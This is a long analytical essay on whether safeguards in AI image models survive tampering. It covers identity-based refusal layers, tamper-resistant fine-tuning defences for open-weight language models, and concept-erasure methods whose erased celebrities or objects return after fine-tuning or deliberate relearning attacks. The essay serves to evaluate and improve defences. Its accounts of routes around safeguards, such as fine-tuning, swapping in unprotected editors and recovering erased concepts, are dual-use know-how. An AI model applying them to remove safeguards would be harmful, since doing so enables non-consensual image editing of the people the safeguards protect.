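An attacker can use an unprotected editor instead of removing the refusal. Suppose removal takes 20 hours, and the best unprotected editor gives slightly worse pictures that need 3 hours of retouching. The refusal then adds only 3 hours to the attacker's work. If a developer makes the refusal fifty times harder to remove, removal takes 1,000 hours, but the attacker still loses only 3. If an unprotected editor is equally good, the refusal adds no work, however strong it is.

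Li and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker with unlimited resources could discard all the protected parameters and train the model from scratch, which sets an upper limit on the cost of removal. Hardly anyone would need to go that far while a capable editor is already available for download. If the developer or someone else released the editor before a layer like the one in *IDGuard* was added, that download may even be the same editor without the layer. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved. Grebe and colleagues make a related objection to protections that depend on the model's provider, since an attacker can choose an unrestricted editor instead.

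The comparison assumes that people look for the easiest way around the refusal, and many do not. Someone who wants to embarrass a colleague may try the editing app on their phone and give up when it refuses. If the app runs on a model with an embedded refusal, and the developer's fine-tuning did not break that refusal, this person gets no picture, even though a determined attacker could make one. The benefit shrinks once others offer an unprotected version that is just as easy to use.

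A refusal can also hinder misuse when the protected editor is much better than any editor without one. Switching to an unprotected editor then gives much worse results, so making the refusal harder to remove does make misuse more difficult. This advantage lasts until someone releases a comparable editor without the refusal, so it depends on other developers as well as on the strength of the safeguard.

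## What do the published tests of these identity layers prove?

The designers of both identity layers say that their refusals resist tampering. In the abstract of *IDGuard*, Dai, Fei and Huang claim 100% protection and "excellent robustness against image and model attacks". Dai and colleagues make the same two claims for Secure Swap, and say it is robust both online and offline. In a summary for general readers, they add that the system can keep working "even when someone tries to trick or break it".

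The abstracts support these claims only in general terms. Neither names any specific model attack or gives the number of people and photos in the tests. "Model attack" could mean slight random changes to the weights, pruning to shrink the file, or long fine-tuning on protected faces, and a layer that survives the first might not survive the last. Secure Swap's offline claim is probably the more demanding one, since "offline" presumably means attackers run the model on their own computers.

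A score of 100% is also hard to interpret without the rate of false refusals, because an editor that spoiled every photo would protect everyone on the list. Both teams say their models still work for other people, but neither abstract gives that rate. For people not on the list, the only figure in the Secure Swap abstract is a decoder's accuracy in reading the watermark, which is over 99%.

### What a perfect score can rule out

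A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each photo of a protected person has the same chance p of getting past the refusal, and the results are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n photos is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 photos the limit is 0.3%. At any higher failure rate, a perfect score would occur less than one time in twenty.

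But photos of the same person are not independent, because a model that recognises someone in one picture will probably recognise them in the next. Suppose the 1,000 photos show only ten people, and each person's photos either all fail or all succeed. The test then contains only ten independent observations, and the limit rises to 26%. Even if about a quarter of the people a developer might add to the list were unprotected, the test would have a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

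Real tests fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure where with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the results for photos of the same person are independent and 1 if they are always the same. A test with n photos in total, m of each person, gives about as much information as one with n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent photos. The table applies this formula to ten people with 100 photos each.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent photos | 95% upper limit on failures |
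|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

At a correlation of 0.5, taking ten times as many photos of the same ten people would lower the limit only from 14.0% to 13.9%. Spreading the original 1,000 photos over 100 people would lower it to 1.6%.

When someone attacks the model by fine-tuning it, every photo then passes through the same altered weights, so 1,000 photos test only one attack. If three repetitions of the attack with different random seeds all fail, the chance that another repetition would succeed could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

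These limits account only for chance. They assume that the test photos resemble the photos people will submit later, but an attacker can pick the most promising ones. Even at a failure rate of 0.3%, someone who tried 300 independent photos of a president would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the identity layer without altering the model.

### Attackers who know the design

Designers are usually the first to attack their own defence, and they can easily miss its weak point. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences against doctored inputs. The designers had already tested these defences with attacks that took account of how they worked, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen. They had to tailor their attacks because no single strategy would have worked on every defence. Doctored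 inputs leave the model unchanged, while fine-tuning alters it, so these results can't predict how often identity layers fail. But they are a good reason not to treat surviving a standard set of attacks as proof of robustness.

Deleting the identity layer is an obvious attack to test. The attack may fail if the designers trained the rest of the editor to depend on the layer. A test showing that deletion ruins ordinary edits would support *IDGuard*'s claim of robustness, at least against this attack.

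A test that deletes the identity layer but leaves the ID Extractor alone would not show what happens when an attacker alters the extractor, the part that tells the layer who is in the photo. That attack could be easier, because ordinary edits may work as long as the layer supplies suitable values, even if the extractor identifies people incorrectly.

Secure Swap may have an advantage here. If the identity signal that the swap needs also controls the refusal, tampering with recognition also damages the swap. The advantage lasts only if an attacker cannot easily separate the two uses.

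A test should also include attackers who use some data to train a substitute for the protective part, because a little training data was enough to defeat the earlier passport layers.

### Attackers who keep training

Language models provide the clearest record of how such claims hold up under outside testing. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a training method meant to preserve a model's safeguards through later fine-tuning. Its designers called it the first method to prove robust under their own red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break it. They also thanked Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei, Nicholas Carlini, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson for useful discussions, and all five then took part in an independent retest.

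Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. They retested TAR and another method, RepNoise. According to Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) in *A Few Steps Further*, small changes to the attack, such as changing the random seed, fine-tuning software or training data, overturned the original conclusions. Any attacker might make such changes without knowing anything about the defence.

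Zloczower and colleagues then tested an even simpler change, further training. They applied six defences to four open-weight language models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful questions and answers, in three runs with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Each run made three passes through 9,000 examples. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were to someone making a harmful request.

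The score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and a version without these defences reached 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference there. In other runs the score rose less, by as little as 0.022. Each combination had only one run, and all runs used the same data and training objective.

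These results show that surviving a short attack is weak evidence of surviving a long one, but they don't show that an identity layer in an image editor would fail. The attacker decides when to stop, and few attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier advice from Carlini and other security researchers to check that doubling the length of an attack does not make it more successful.

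*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, another defence for language models, and reports results for increasing numbers of fine-tuning steps and for four categories of attack adapted to the defence. PATCHER's lead over rival methods stayed consistent as the number of steps grew. That is better evidence than a test against one short attack, but every method could have got worse at the same pace. The designers also limit their conclusion to attackers who train for longer on a data set of fixed size, and a real attacker can collect more examples.

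### What a convincing test would measure

A test of an identity layer should plot two success rates against the attacker's effort, measured in computing time, training steps and number of photos. S(b) is the share of protected people's photos that the altered editor edits successfully after effort b, and Q(b) is the share for everybody else. The attack has succeeded when S(b) is close to Q(b) and Q(b) is still close to its value before the attack.

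Suppose an editor succeeds on 90% of ordinary photos at release and on none of the protected people's. After ten hours of fine-tuning, it succeeds on 85% of ordinary photos and 60% of protected people's. The attacker has most of what they wanted, even though the refusal still blocks some edits. If the figures were 30% and 25% instead, fine-tuning would have removed most of the refusal but also made the editor much less useful. Reporting only the share of blocked edits would make the second attack look less successful than the first without showing why.

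Results from Zloczower and colleagues show how much the second curve matters. The table gives four of their runs at the highest learning rate. Vaccine, CTRAP and VAA are defences. Capability is the share of correct answers on four general tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability before the attack | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
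| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a more harmful and more capable model. The attack on VAA with Qwen3 also restored some harmful behaviour, but left a model that may be of little use. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, but had already reduced its capability before the attack, from the undefended model's starting value of 0.664. An identity layer could have a similar hidden drawback if it makes the editor worse for everyone before any attack begins.

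An editor with an identity layer is better compared with one that learned to refuse to edit the same people through ordinary training. If both lose their refusal after the same effort, the layer has added nothing to tuning resistance, the ability of a safeguard to survive fine-tuning. Testers would learn little about S(b) from attacking an unprotected editor in the same way, because it edits protected people from the start.

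The test should divide its material by person as well as by photo. Some people should be on the protected list during training, some should be added later, and others should stay off it, including relatives and lookalikes who might trigger false refusals. If an attacker fine-tunes the editor on photos of five protected people, the tester should check those five separately from the rest of the list, to see how much the attack also weakened refusals for everyone else on it.

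The test should also include benign fine-tuning, and the choice of data matters. In tests of PATCHER, general instructions interfered more with the defence than mathematical problems did, possibly because general instructions look more like the harmful examples. By analogy, fine-tuning on a photographer's portraits may weaken a face-based refusal more than fine-tuning on pictures of furniture. A developer who tests only with furniture could wrongly conclude that ordinary customers' fine-tuning will leave the refusal intact.

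### Independent replication

Many developers do not seem to publish such tests, even for well-known language models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models comprehensively evaluate the risks their models pose after someone removes the safeguards. It offers software for testing these models with and without adversarial pressure.

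No other group appears to have published a test of *IDGuard* or Secure Swap. The nearest example is a test of FaceLock, a cloak meant to stop later edits from resembling the person. *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay* (2024) reported a face-recognition score of 0.356 for edited portraits from one collection when FaceLock was used, the best result among the methods compared (lower scores mean better protection). FaceLock still scored best after two kinds of processing meant to remove the cloak, with scores of 0.371 and 0.504.

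Zerkowski and colleagues, in *Revisiting "Edit Away and My Face Will Not Stay"*, tried to reproduce the original paper's results. They obtained some successful pictures, but only a small fraction matched the consistently high quality of those in the original paper. They also questioned the many evaluations that measure how well the edited picture follows the prompt, and wanted more attention to the trade-off between hiding a person's identity and preserving the original photo. They added an extension that made the defence more robust.

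Cloaks are a different technology, so their mixed replication results are not direct evidence about identity layers. But an outside tester could examine an identity layer in the same way if its designers released the protected model, its code and the list of test identities. Using the designers' own model would also prevent a dispute over whether the tester had built the defence badly.

The ICML conference, which accepted the Secure Swap paper in 2025, introduced a policy of publishing reviews of accepted papers and the responses to them, so those for Secure Swap should be public. They can show whether reviewers asked about replacing the extractor or fine-tuning for longer, although reviewers normally judge the reported experiments without repeating them.

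## Does fine-tuning bring back people whom a model was made to forget?

Outside researchers have tested concept erasure, but not identity layers. Several groups have taken image generators that no longer drew a named person or object, trained them further and checked whether the ability returned. With most erasure methods it did, even when the new training pictures showed none of the erased people. One method, UCE, kept models from relearning nearly all of 100 erased celebrities during ordinary fine-tuning. It did much worse when researchers deliberately tried to restore erased objects.

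### Three ways to make a generator forget a name

A diffusion model predicts the noise in a spoiled picture, and the prompt shifts that prediction. ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, retrains the model so that a person's name no longer shifts it towards that person. Let ε₀ be the original model's prediction, x_t the noisy picture, c the name and ∅ an empty prompt. The model learns to respond to the name with:

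target = ε₀(x_t, ∅) − η · [ε₀(x_t, c) − ε₀(x_t, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the change the name makes to the prediction, and η sets how strongly training pushes in the opposite direction. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 at some point in the picture with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the name. If η is 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1, so training teaches the model to steer the picture away from the person when the prompt contains the name.

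UCE (Unified Concept Editing) doesn't need repeated training steps. It calculates new weights for the cross-attention layers directly from an equation, which is why researchers call it a closed-form edit. A cross-attention layer multiplies the numbers that stand for a word by a weight matrix W. To erase the name c, UCE looks for a matrix W′ that treats it like a general term a, such as "a person":

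W′c = Wa

For a single name, the smallest change that achieves this is:

W′ = W + W(a − c)cᵀ / (c · c)

The edit can also shift any other word k, by (c · k) / (c · c) times as much as it shifts the name. A word shifts 30% as much as the name if this ratio is 0.3, and doesn't change if it is 0. UCE therefore accounts for both the names to erase and the words to preserve when it solves for the edit.

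MACE (mass concept erasure) combines the two approaches. In a prompt such as "a portrait of" followed by a name, the neighbouring words come to carry information about the person. MACE uses a closed-form edit so that the model processes those words as if a general term had replaced the name. It then trains LoRA matrices to weaken the link between the name and the regions of the picture.

### Forgetting a face instead of a name

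All three methods start from words, whereas PIU alters Arc2Face, a generator that starts from a face embedding. GUIDE, an earlier method for faces, made a generator replace the forgotten person with another identity, called an "anchor". Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues note that GUIDE works only with generative adversarial networks, an older family of generators trained against a second network.

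PIU applies the anchor method to a diffusion model, Arc2Face. It uses the ESD formula but replaces the empty prompt with the anchor's embedding, because Arc2Face draws a generic face even without an identity. A second training term keeps the output for other people close to the original model's. Training changes little if the anchor resembles the forgotten person too closely, but a very distant anchor lowers image quality. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues settled on anchors with a cosine similarity to the person of about 0.2.

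They erased 50 people, each from a fresh copy of Arc2Face, and tested the results on photos kept out of training. The first two columns of the table give the average similarity between the generated faces and the person in the input. The last column is a combined score for forgetting the right person and keeping the others, based on which person's average embedding is nearest to each generated face. WID is an earlier method for erasing identities.

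| Method | Similarity, forgotten person | Similarity, other people | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.28 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 88.96 |

UCE lowered the similarity somewhat, but its combined score was almost the same as the unaltered model's. WID removed the person about as well as PIU did but damaged everyone else's likeness.

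Training a model to match a person's embedding to another face, called the anchor, isn't enough to erase that person. In a smaller test with ten people, this training alone left a similarity of 0.56 and a combined score of 1.6. Also training the model to move away from the original person, with η set to 1, changed these to 0.34 and 82.1. The paper's main experiments end with the erasure and don't include further fine-tuning of the altered generator.

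### One hundred erased celebrities

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) ran the test that is missing for PIU, but with names. They used each of seven methods to erase the same 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then gave each resulting model prompts such as "A portrait of [celebrity's name]" and ran the pictures through the Giphy Celebrity Detector, an open-source face classifier. The score is the share of pictures for which the detector's top prediction was the person named in the prompt. The detector is over 99% accurate on celebrity pictures from the original model, so that model should score close to 100%.

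Next they fine-tuned each model on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities and repeated the test. They use the term "concept resurgence" for the return of an erased concept after such training. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Method | How it erases | Recognised before fine-tuning | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Retrains weights | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | Retrains weights, with a similar aim to ESD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
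| EraseDiff | Retrains weights to forget and preserve together | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SalUn | Finds the most influential weights and retrains them | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | Finds the most influential weights and retrains them | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| MACE | Closed-form edit plus LoRA | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 0.1% | 0.4% |

SDD and SalUn had not erased the celebrities well before fine-tuning, so their high final scores are weaker evidence of its effect. The clearest evidence comes from EraseDiff, whose model produced no recognisable pictures of the 100 people before fine-tuning but produced them in more than two thirds of cases afterwards. The fine-tuning set contained none of these people, so the information about their faces must still have been in the weights after the seemingly perfect erasure.

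The fine-tuning pictures that Suriyakumar and colleagues describe as "seemingly unrelated" showed different individuals from the forgotten ones, but they were still pictures of famous people, with captions much like the test prompts. They were also generated rather than photographed. If the original Stable Diffusion made them, training on them may have pulled each model back towards its old behaviour more strongly than real photos would have. Fine-tuning on real photos of other subjects might therefore cause less resurgence than the table suggests.

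Even a little fine-tuning can partly bring back erased people. In a separate test with ten celebrities erased by MACE, the recognition rate reached 16% after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures, and 12% after only 20 training steps on 250 pictures. ESD showed less resurgence when fewer people had been erased, but the number erased made no clear difference with the other six methods.

The pattern was less uniform for things other than people. After fine-tuning on other objects, ESD's score for three erased kinds of object rose from 19.2% to 99.0% and EraseDiff's from 0.2% to 99.5%, but MACE's stayed near 4%. Iron Man, the only fictional character in the study, came back in at most 36.7% of pictures with any method. For fewer than 1% of prompts, fine-tuned models also drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in response to "a photo of an airplane". A filter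 that checks prompts for forbidden words would have missed the car because the word wasn't in the prompt.

### Why UCE held

UCE's result is more striking because the test was harsher. Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all the weights of the UCE model, but fine-tuned the others with LoRA. When they tried LoRA on the UCE model too, they found no sign of resurgence. The result also held in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UCE's score went from 0.2% to 0.4% while ESD's rose from 29.1% to 92.9%.

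Their explanation is a conjecture based partly on what each method changes. UCE maps the name itself to a more general term. MACE works on the words around the name and never directly trains the name to behave like the general term. It also does part of its erasing through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may undo that part. A celebrity's name is also an easy target for an edit to how the model processes words, because the model relies almost entirely on the name to produce the face, whereas many different words can lead it to depict violence.

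Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, where UCE makes its edit, to check whether the celebrities had stayed erased simply because fine-tuning mostly changed other layers. The celebrities still did not return, and the average score stayed at or below 0.4% with 5, 10 or 100 people erased.

The location of the edit can't be the whole explanation either. ESD also worked mainly on the cross-attention layers in these experiments, yet it lost almost all of its erasure. Letting ESD change all the weights helped only marginally. The direct mapping from name to general term is therefore the more plausible reason, but no experiment in this study isolated it, for example by training a model step by step towards the same mapping and comparing the two.

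UCE's stability is less impressive on prompts for hateful, violent and similar content, because it had erased little of that content to begin with. A classifier flagged 64.9% of its pictures before fine-tuning and 67.0% afterwards. For ESD, the share rose from 54.7% to 84.0%.

### A study that seems to disagree

A study by He and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about UCE. It found that changes to an image model, including UCE's, generally do not persist through fine-tuning, although UCE's lasted better than those of ReFACT, which rewrites facts in the text encoder. The choice of model can't explain the difference between the studies, because both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their main tests.

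The tasks differ more. He and colleagues used UCE against gender stereotypes and unsafe content, never to erase a person. A gender ratio can shift gradually, and they counted a shift in either direction as a weakening of the edit. An erased face counts as having come back only if a detector can recognise it.

He and colleagues' results with ReFACT also suggest that edits tied to a name or title are more likely to survive fine-tuning. Edits that changed who holds a role such as "the Prince of Wales" still worked in about 84% of tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after LoRA fine-tuning. The researchers say these edits are less sensitive to fine-tuning than the gender edits.

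For unsafe content, at least, the result also depends on the counting method. Human raters judged one picture for each of 50 prompts. They rated 10 pictures as unsafe from the original model, 2 after UCE, and 8 after full fine-tuning of the UCE model. By this count, fine-tuning seems to undo nearly all of UCE's effect. The count omits pictures that Stable Diffusion's filter suspected were unsafe and replaced with black ones, because the raters could not judge them. The next table adds these blocked pictures to the unsafe ones. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

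| Fine-tuning | With UCE: unsafe + blocked | Without UCE: unsafe + blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 7 = 9 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Full | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| DoRA | 5 + 0 = 5 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| LoRA | 11 + 4 = 15 | 14 + 4 = 18 |

By this count, UCE's effect survived full fine-tuning and DoRA, but LoRA removed most of it. The filter makes mistakes, so some of the blocked pictures were probably harmless. Still, it blocked ten pictures each from the fully fine-tuned and DoRA models without UCE, and none from their counterparts with UCE. That difference would not be there if fine-tuning had wiped out the edit.

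The loss under LoRA still needs explaining, since Suriyakumar and colleagues saw no resurgence when they applied LoRA after UCE. The text encoder may be the reason. UCE's edit responds to the particular numbers the encoder produces for a word, so if fine-tuning changes those numbers, the edit may no longer match them. The results from He and colleagues cannot settle the question, because they say in one place that their LoRA runs trained only the text encoder and in another that they kept it fixed.

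The type of edit and the measure explain much of the disagreement, and the training data may explain some of the rest. He and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,220 manga-style pictures, which change a model's output more visibly than 250 portraits do. The celebrity study is more relevant to erased names, but it doesn't show that UCE would protect a person against someone trying to recover the face.

### Bringing a concept back on purpose

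Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested deliberate recovery, or a relearning attack. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore each in two ways. One was to run ESD's training in reverse. The other was DreamBooth. An image classifier checked whether the objects were recognisable, with these average results:

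| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reverse training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Reverse training undid ESD completely. DreamBooth and reverse training each removed most of UCE's effect, but neither brought the average back to its original level. Restoring one erased object took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reverse training on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

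Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves a concept dormant in the model. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than the celebrity test, because both attacks supply information about the erased object. DreamBooth trains the model on pictures of it, and reverse training appears to take its targets from the model before erasure. Without a comparison model that had never been trained on the object, it is hard to tell whether the attacks restored an old ability or taught a new one.

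Some of the scores look like new learning, because a model that had only regained its old ability should not beat the original by a wide margin. After DreamBooth, the UCE model drew recognisable chain saws 98.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the original. The similarity score for the ESD model's pictures in the style of Rembrandt reached 0.870 after DreamBooth, compared with 0.186 for the original. But DreamBooth lowered the UCE model's score for golf balls, which UCE had barely erased, from 68.5% to 15.0%.

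If six minutes of training gives back a usable picture, an attacker has no reason to care whether the model had retained the subject or learned it again. The distinction matters to developers because perfect erasure would leave nothing to recover but would not prevent relearning. Anyone with a few photos of a person can teach that person to a model that has never seen them, as the thousands of celebrity models on Civitai show.

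*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports similar results for a different set of erasure methods after a short, deliberate attempt to restore Van Gogh's style, also in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After the attempt, the models treated with ESD, UCE and two other methods suppressed the style in only 1.5% to 18.5% of pictures. The model treated with AdvUnlearn, which trains a model against simulated attacks, suppressed it in 72.5%, down from 92%.

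AdvUnlearn's good result is surprising, since it was one of the two least durable methods in Alam and colleagues' tests with unsafe content. A developer therefore can't pick a method from a single ranking, because a method's durability with a style or with nudity may be a poor guide to its durability with a person.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that erasure research still relies on. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses it for most experiments to save computing power and adds only a preliminary study of FLUX, in which Barack Obama is one of three erased concepts.

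The numbers probably don't carry over to FLUX, and UCE's are the most doubtful. FLUX has a different text encoder and lacks the separate cross-attention layers that UCE edits in Stable Diffusion, so any version of UCE for FLUX has to edit something else. Even when He and colleagues applied UCE to SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and more similar to it than FLUX is, the model often produced noisy pictures, and they left UCE out of the comparison.

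The general weakness seems to carry over. He and colleagues used UCE to erase unsafe content from a FLUX model, which reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 11 in 50 to 3. Fine-tuning then raised the number to 7. The same fine-tuning without UCE gave 9, so most of UCE's benefit was gone, but a difference of a few pictures could easily be chance.

Deliberate recovery works on FLUX too. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion worked poorly on FLUX, but that light fine-tuning adapted to FLUX restored erased concepts. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, compared the two families and raised the average rate of nudity after erasure from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX.1 dev and from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their attacker also had the original, unerased model. This is realistic for open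 weights, but erasure does little against someone who can use the original instead.

Neither comparison shows whether fine-tuning a current model would bring back a list of people erased from it. Tae and colleagues did not test UCE, and their main results concern nudity, violence, artistic styles and general concepts such as objects and relationships. FLUX.1 is also a generation behind the FLUX.2 editors.

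### From a forgotten name to a refused face

In the celebrity test, the face has to come from the model's weights, but in an edit it comes from the user's photo. Removing a refusal therefore doesn't require the model to contain any information about the protected person. The model only has to edit that person's photo as it already edits everyone else's, so a refusal could be easier to remove than an erasure.

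The celebrity results still suggest that fine-tuning might weaken a refusal that a developer trains into a model's ordinary weights. Six of the seven erasing methods failed to a large extent even though the fine-tuning pictures showed only people who had not been erased.

UCE has the best record of durability and has worked on names, but when Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues adapted it to face embeddings, it failed to erase people even before any fine-tuning. UCE's edit resembles an identity layer in that both make a small, targeted change that depends on who the person is. However, a name gives the model much the same input every time, while two photos of one person produce different embeddings.

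PIU works on faces, including new photos of the same person, so it is the closest of these methods to a refusal based on identity. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune a PIU model on portraits of other people and measure whether the similarity for the forgotten person rises from 0.31 towards the original 0.78. Running the same test on an editor with an identity layer would show whether a separate layer withstands fine-tuning longer than a change to the existing weights.

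## Why does fine-tuning undo a suppressed ability?

The leading explanation is that erasure suppresses the link between a person's name and face but leaves much of the information about the face in the model's weights. A little training then restores the link, even if the training pictures show other people. The alternative explanation is that the model relearns the face from scratch, which would require pictures of the person or some other source of information about them.

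### Suppressed or destroyed

Liu and Zhang define the goal of erasure narrowly, as a model that doesn't produce a picture of the target for any prompt on a list. This condition doesn't cover other prompts or the model's internal signals, so training can satisfy it with a small change that redirects the listed prompts.

Experiments with image classifiers show how small a change can suppress an ability. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), researchers retrained only the final part of a network, which turns internal signals into an answer. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell to zero, while accuracy on everything else stayed at about 93%. Retraining the whole network with the same method gave nearly identical figures. Nobody could have told the two networks apart from their answers alone, although the first still had all its original layers for recognising shapes and textures.

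Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish avoidance from removal. Avoidance steers a model away from a concept it could still draw, while removal makes the concept unlikely however a user steers the model. They tested erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without further changing the weights. In one test, a program used pictures of the erased concept to search for an input that would bring it back. In another, it added extra noise at every step, so that the picture could depart from its usual path, and kept the best of several attempts. The ESD-X version of ESD changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-U changes the other layers. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept.

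| Method | Erased, ordinary prompt | Erased, searched input | Erased, extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-X | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-U | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely, and STEREO trains it against prompts that revive the concept. Both seem to remove more than UCE and ESD do, but they also damage the model's other abilities. The noise test is the better evidence for suppression, because it gives the model no pictures of the concept. Keeping the best of several attempts raises the scores somewhat, but gradient ascent was scored the same way and still reached only 2.7%.

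Another approach is to intervene inside the erased model. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to find features that responded to a concept in the original model and responded less after erasure. They then added the original model's responses back while the erased model generated pictures. In the better of two settings, cats returned in 74% of pictures from the ESD-X model and 76% from the UCE model, while random signals of matching size produced none. But Van Gogh's style returned in at most 15% of pictures with any method tested, and Monet's never did. The study included no named real people. Since the added signals came from the original model, the researchers leave open whether they reactivated an ability the erased model still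 had or supplied one it had lost.

### Remembering or learning afresh

Most recovery tests share this problem, including the deliberate attacks by Liu and Zhang. Rebuilding a picture is also weak evidence. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that a model with churches erased could work backwards from a church photo to starting noise almost as well when the photo's patches were shuffled. This suggests a general ability to reproduce pictures that has little to do with churches.

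The two explanations predict different results for a model that never learned the concept. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless fine-tuning should not bring back forgotten material in a language model retrained without it, but tends to bring it back in one that had it erased.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made this comparison with image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They trained ten networks from scratch without one class of pictures, then compared the internal signals of those networks with the signals of networks that had the class erased. On a scale where 1 means identical, another network trained without the class scored 0.80 on pictures of it. Networks erased by three methods that had cut accuracy on the class to zero scored 0.09 to 0.60. A low score does not prove that a memory remains, because damage also lowers it. One method that ruined accuracy on other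 classes scored 0.02. Yong and colleagues also report that erased networks learned the class faster than networks that had never seen it when both trained on a few pictures, which is stronger evidence that a memory remains.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a result in language models that is hard to explain as new learning. Researchers used erasure to reduce a model's accuracy on a set of facts to zero, then retrained it on a tenth of them. In the worst case, accuracy on the other facts, which were not in the retraining data, rose above 60%.

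The clearest separation comes from networks small enough for researchers to read the knowledge directly from the weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to detect logical rules, such as whether four particular inputs are all true. They erased one rule, then trained the network either on that rule or only on other rules. The table shows the share of networks that could again detect the erased rule at least 80% of the time within 60 rounds of training, and the median number of rounds those networks needed.

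| Erasure | Trained on the erased rule | Trained on other rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100%, 7 rounds | 46%, 37 rounds |
| Subtracting the weight change that strengthens the rule | 100%, 10 rounds | 83%, 14 rounds |
| Training a new network to copy the old one, without the rule | 100%, 17 rounds | 0% |

The new network could learn the rule from examples of it but never from other material. The edited networks often recovered the rule from other material, and their weights had hardly changed direction during erasure. This is good evidence that some recovery depends on what erasure leaves behind, at least in tiny networks.

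This explanation also fits the finding that erased celebrities reappear after a model is trained on portraits of other people. Part of what deliberate attacks achieve could still plausibly come from the model learning the ability anew.

### The linear analysis

Leftover knowledge does not explain why training on something else would bring it back. Suriyakumar and colleagues studied this question in a diffusion model simple enough to analyse on paper. A single weight matrix W predicts the noise ε in a noisy picture x_t:

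predicted noise = W x_t

loss = average of ‖W x_t − ε‖²

A direction is a pattern that someone could add to a picture. The forgotten subspace C contains the directions that belong to the erased concept, and the projection P_C keeps only the part of a signal that lies in C. The analysis assumes perfect erasure, P_C W = 0, so the model's prediction has no component in C.

**The overlap.** The gradient of the loss shows how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradients from the fine-tuning pictures span a second subspace, S. If S and C are not at right angles, part of the training can fall into C. Suriyakumar and colleagues measure the overlap with a number γ between 0 and 1 and derive a minimum for the part of the gradient in C:

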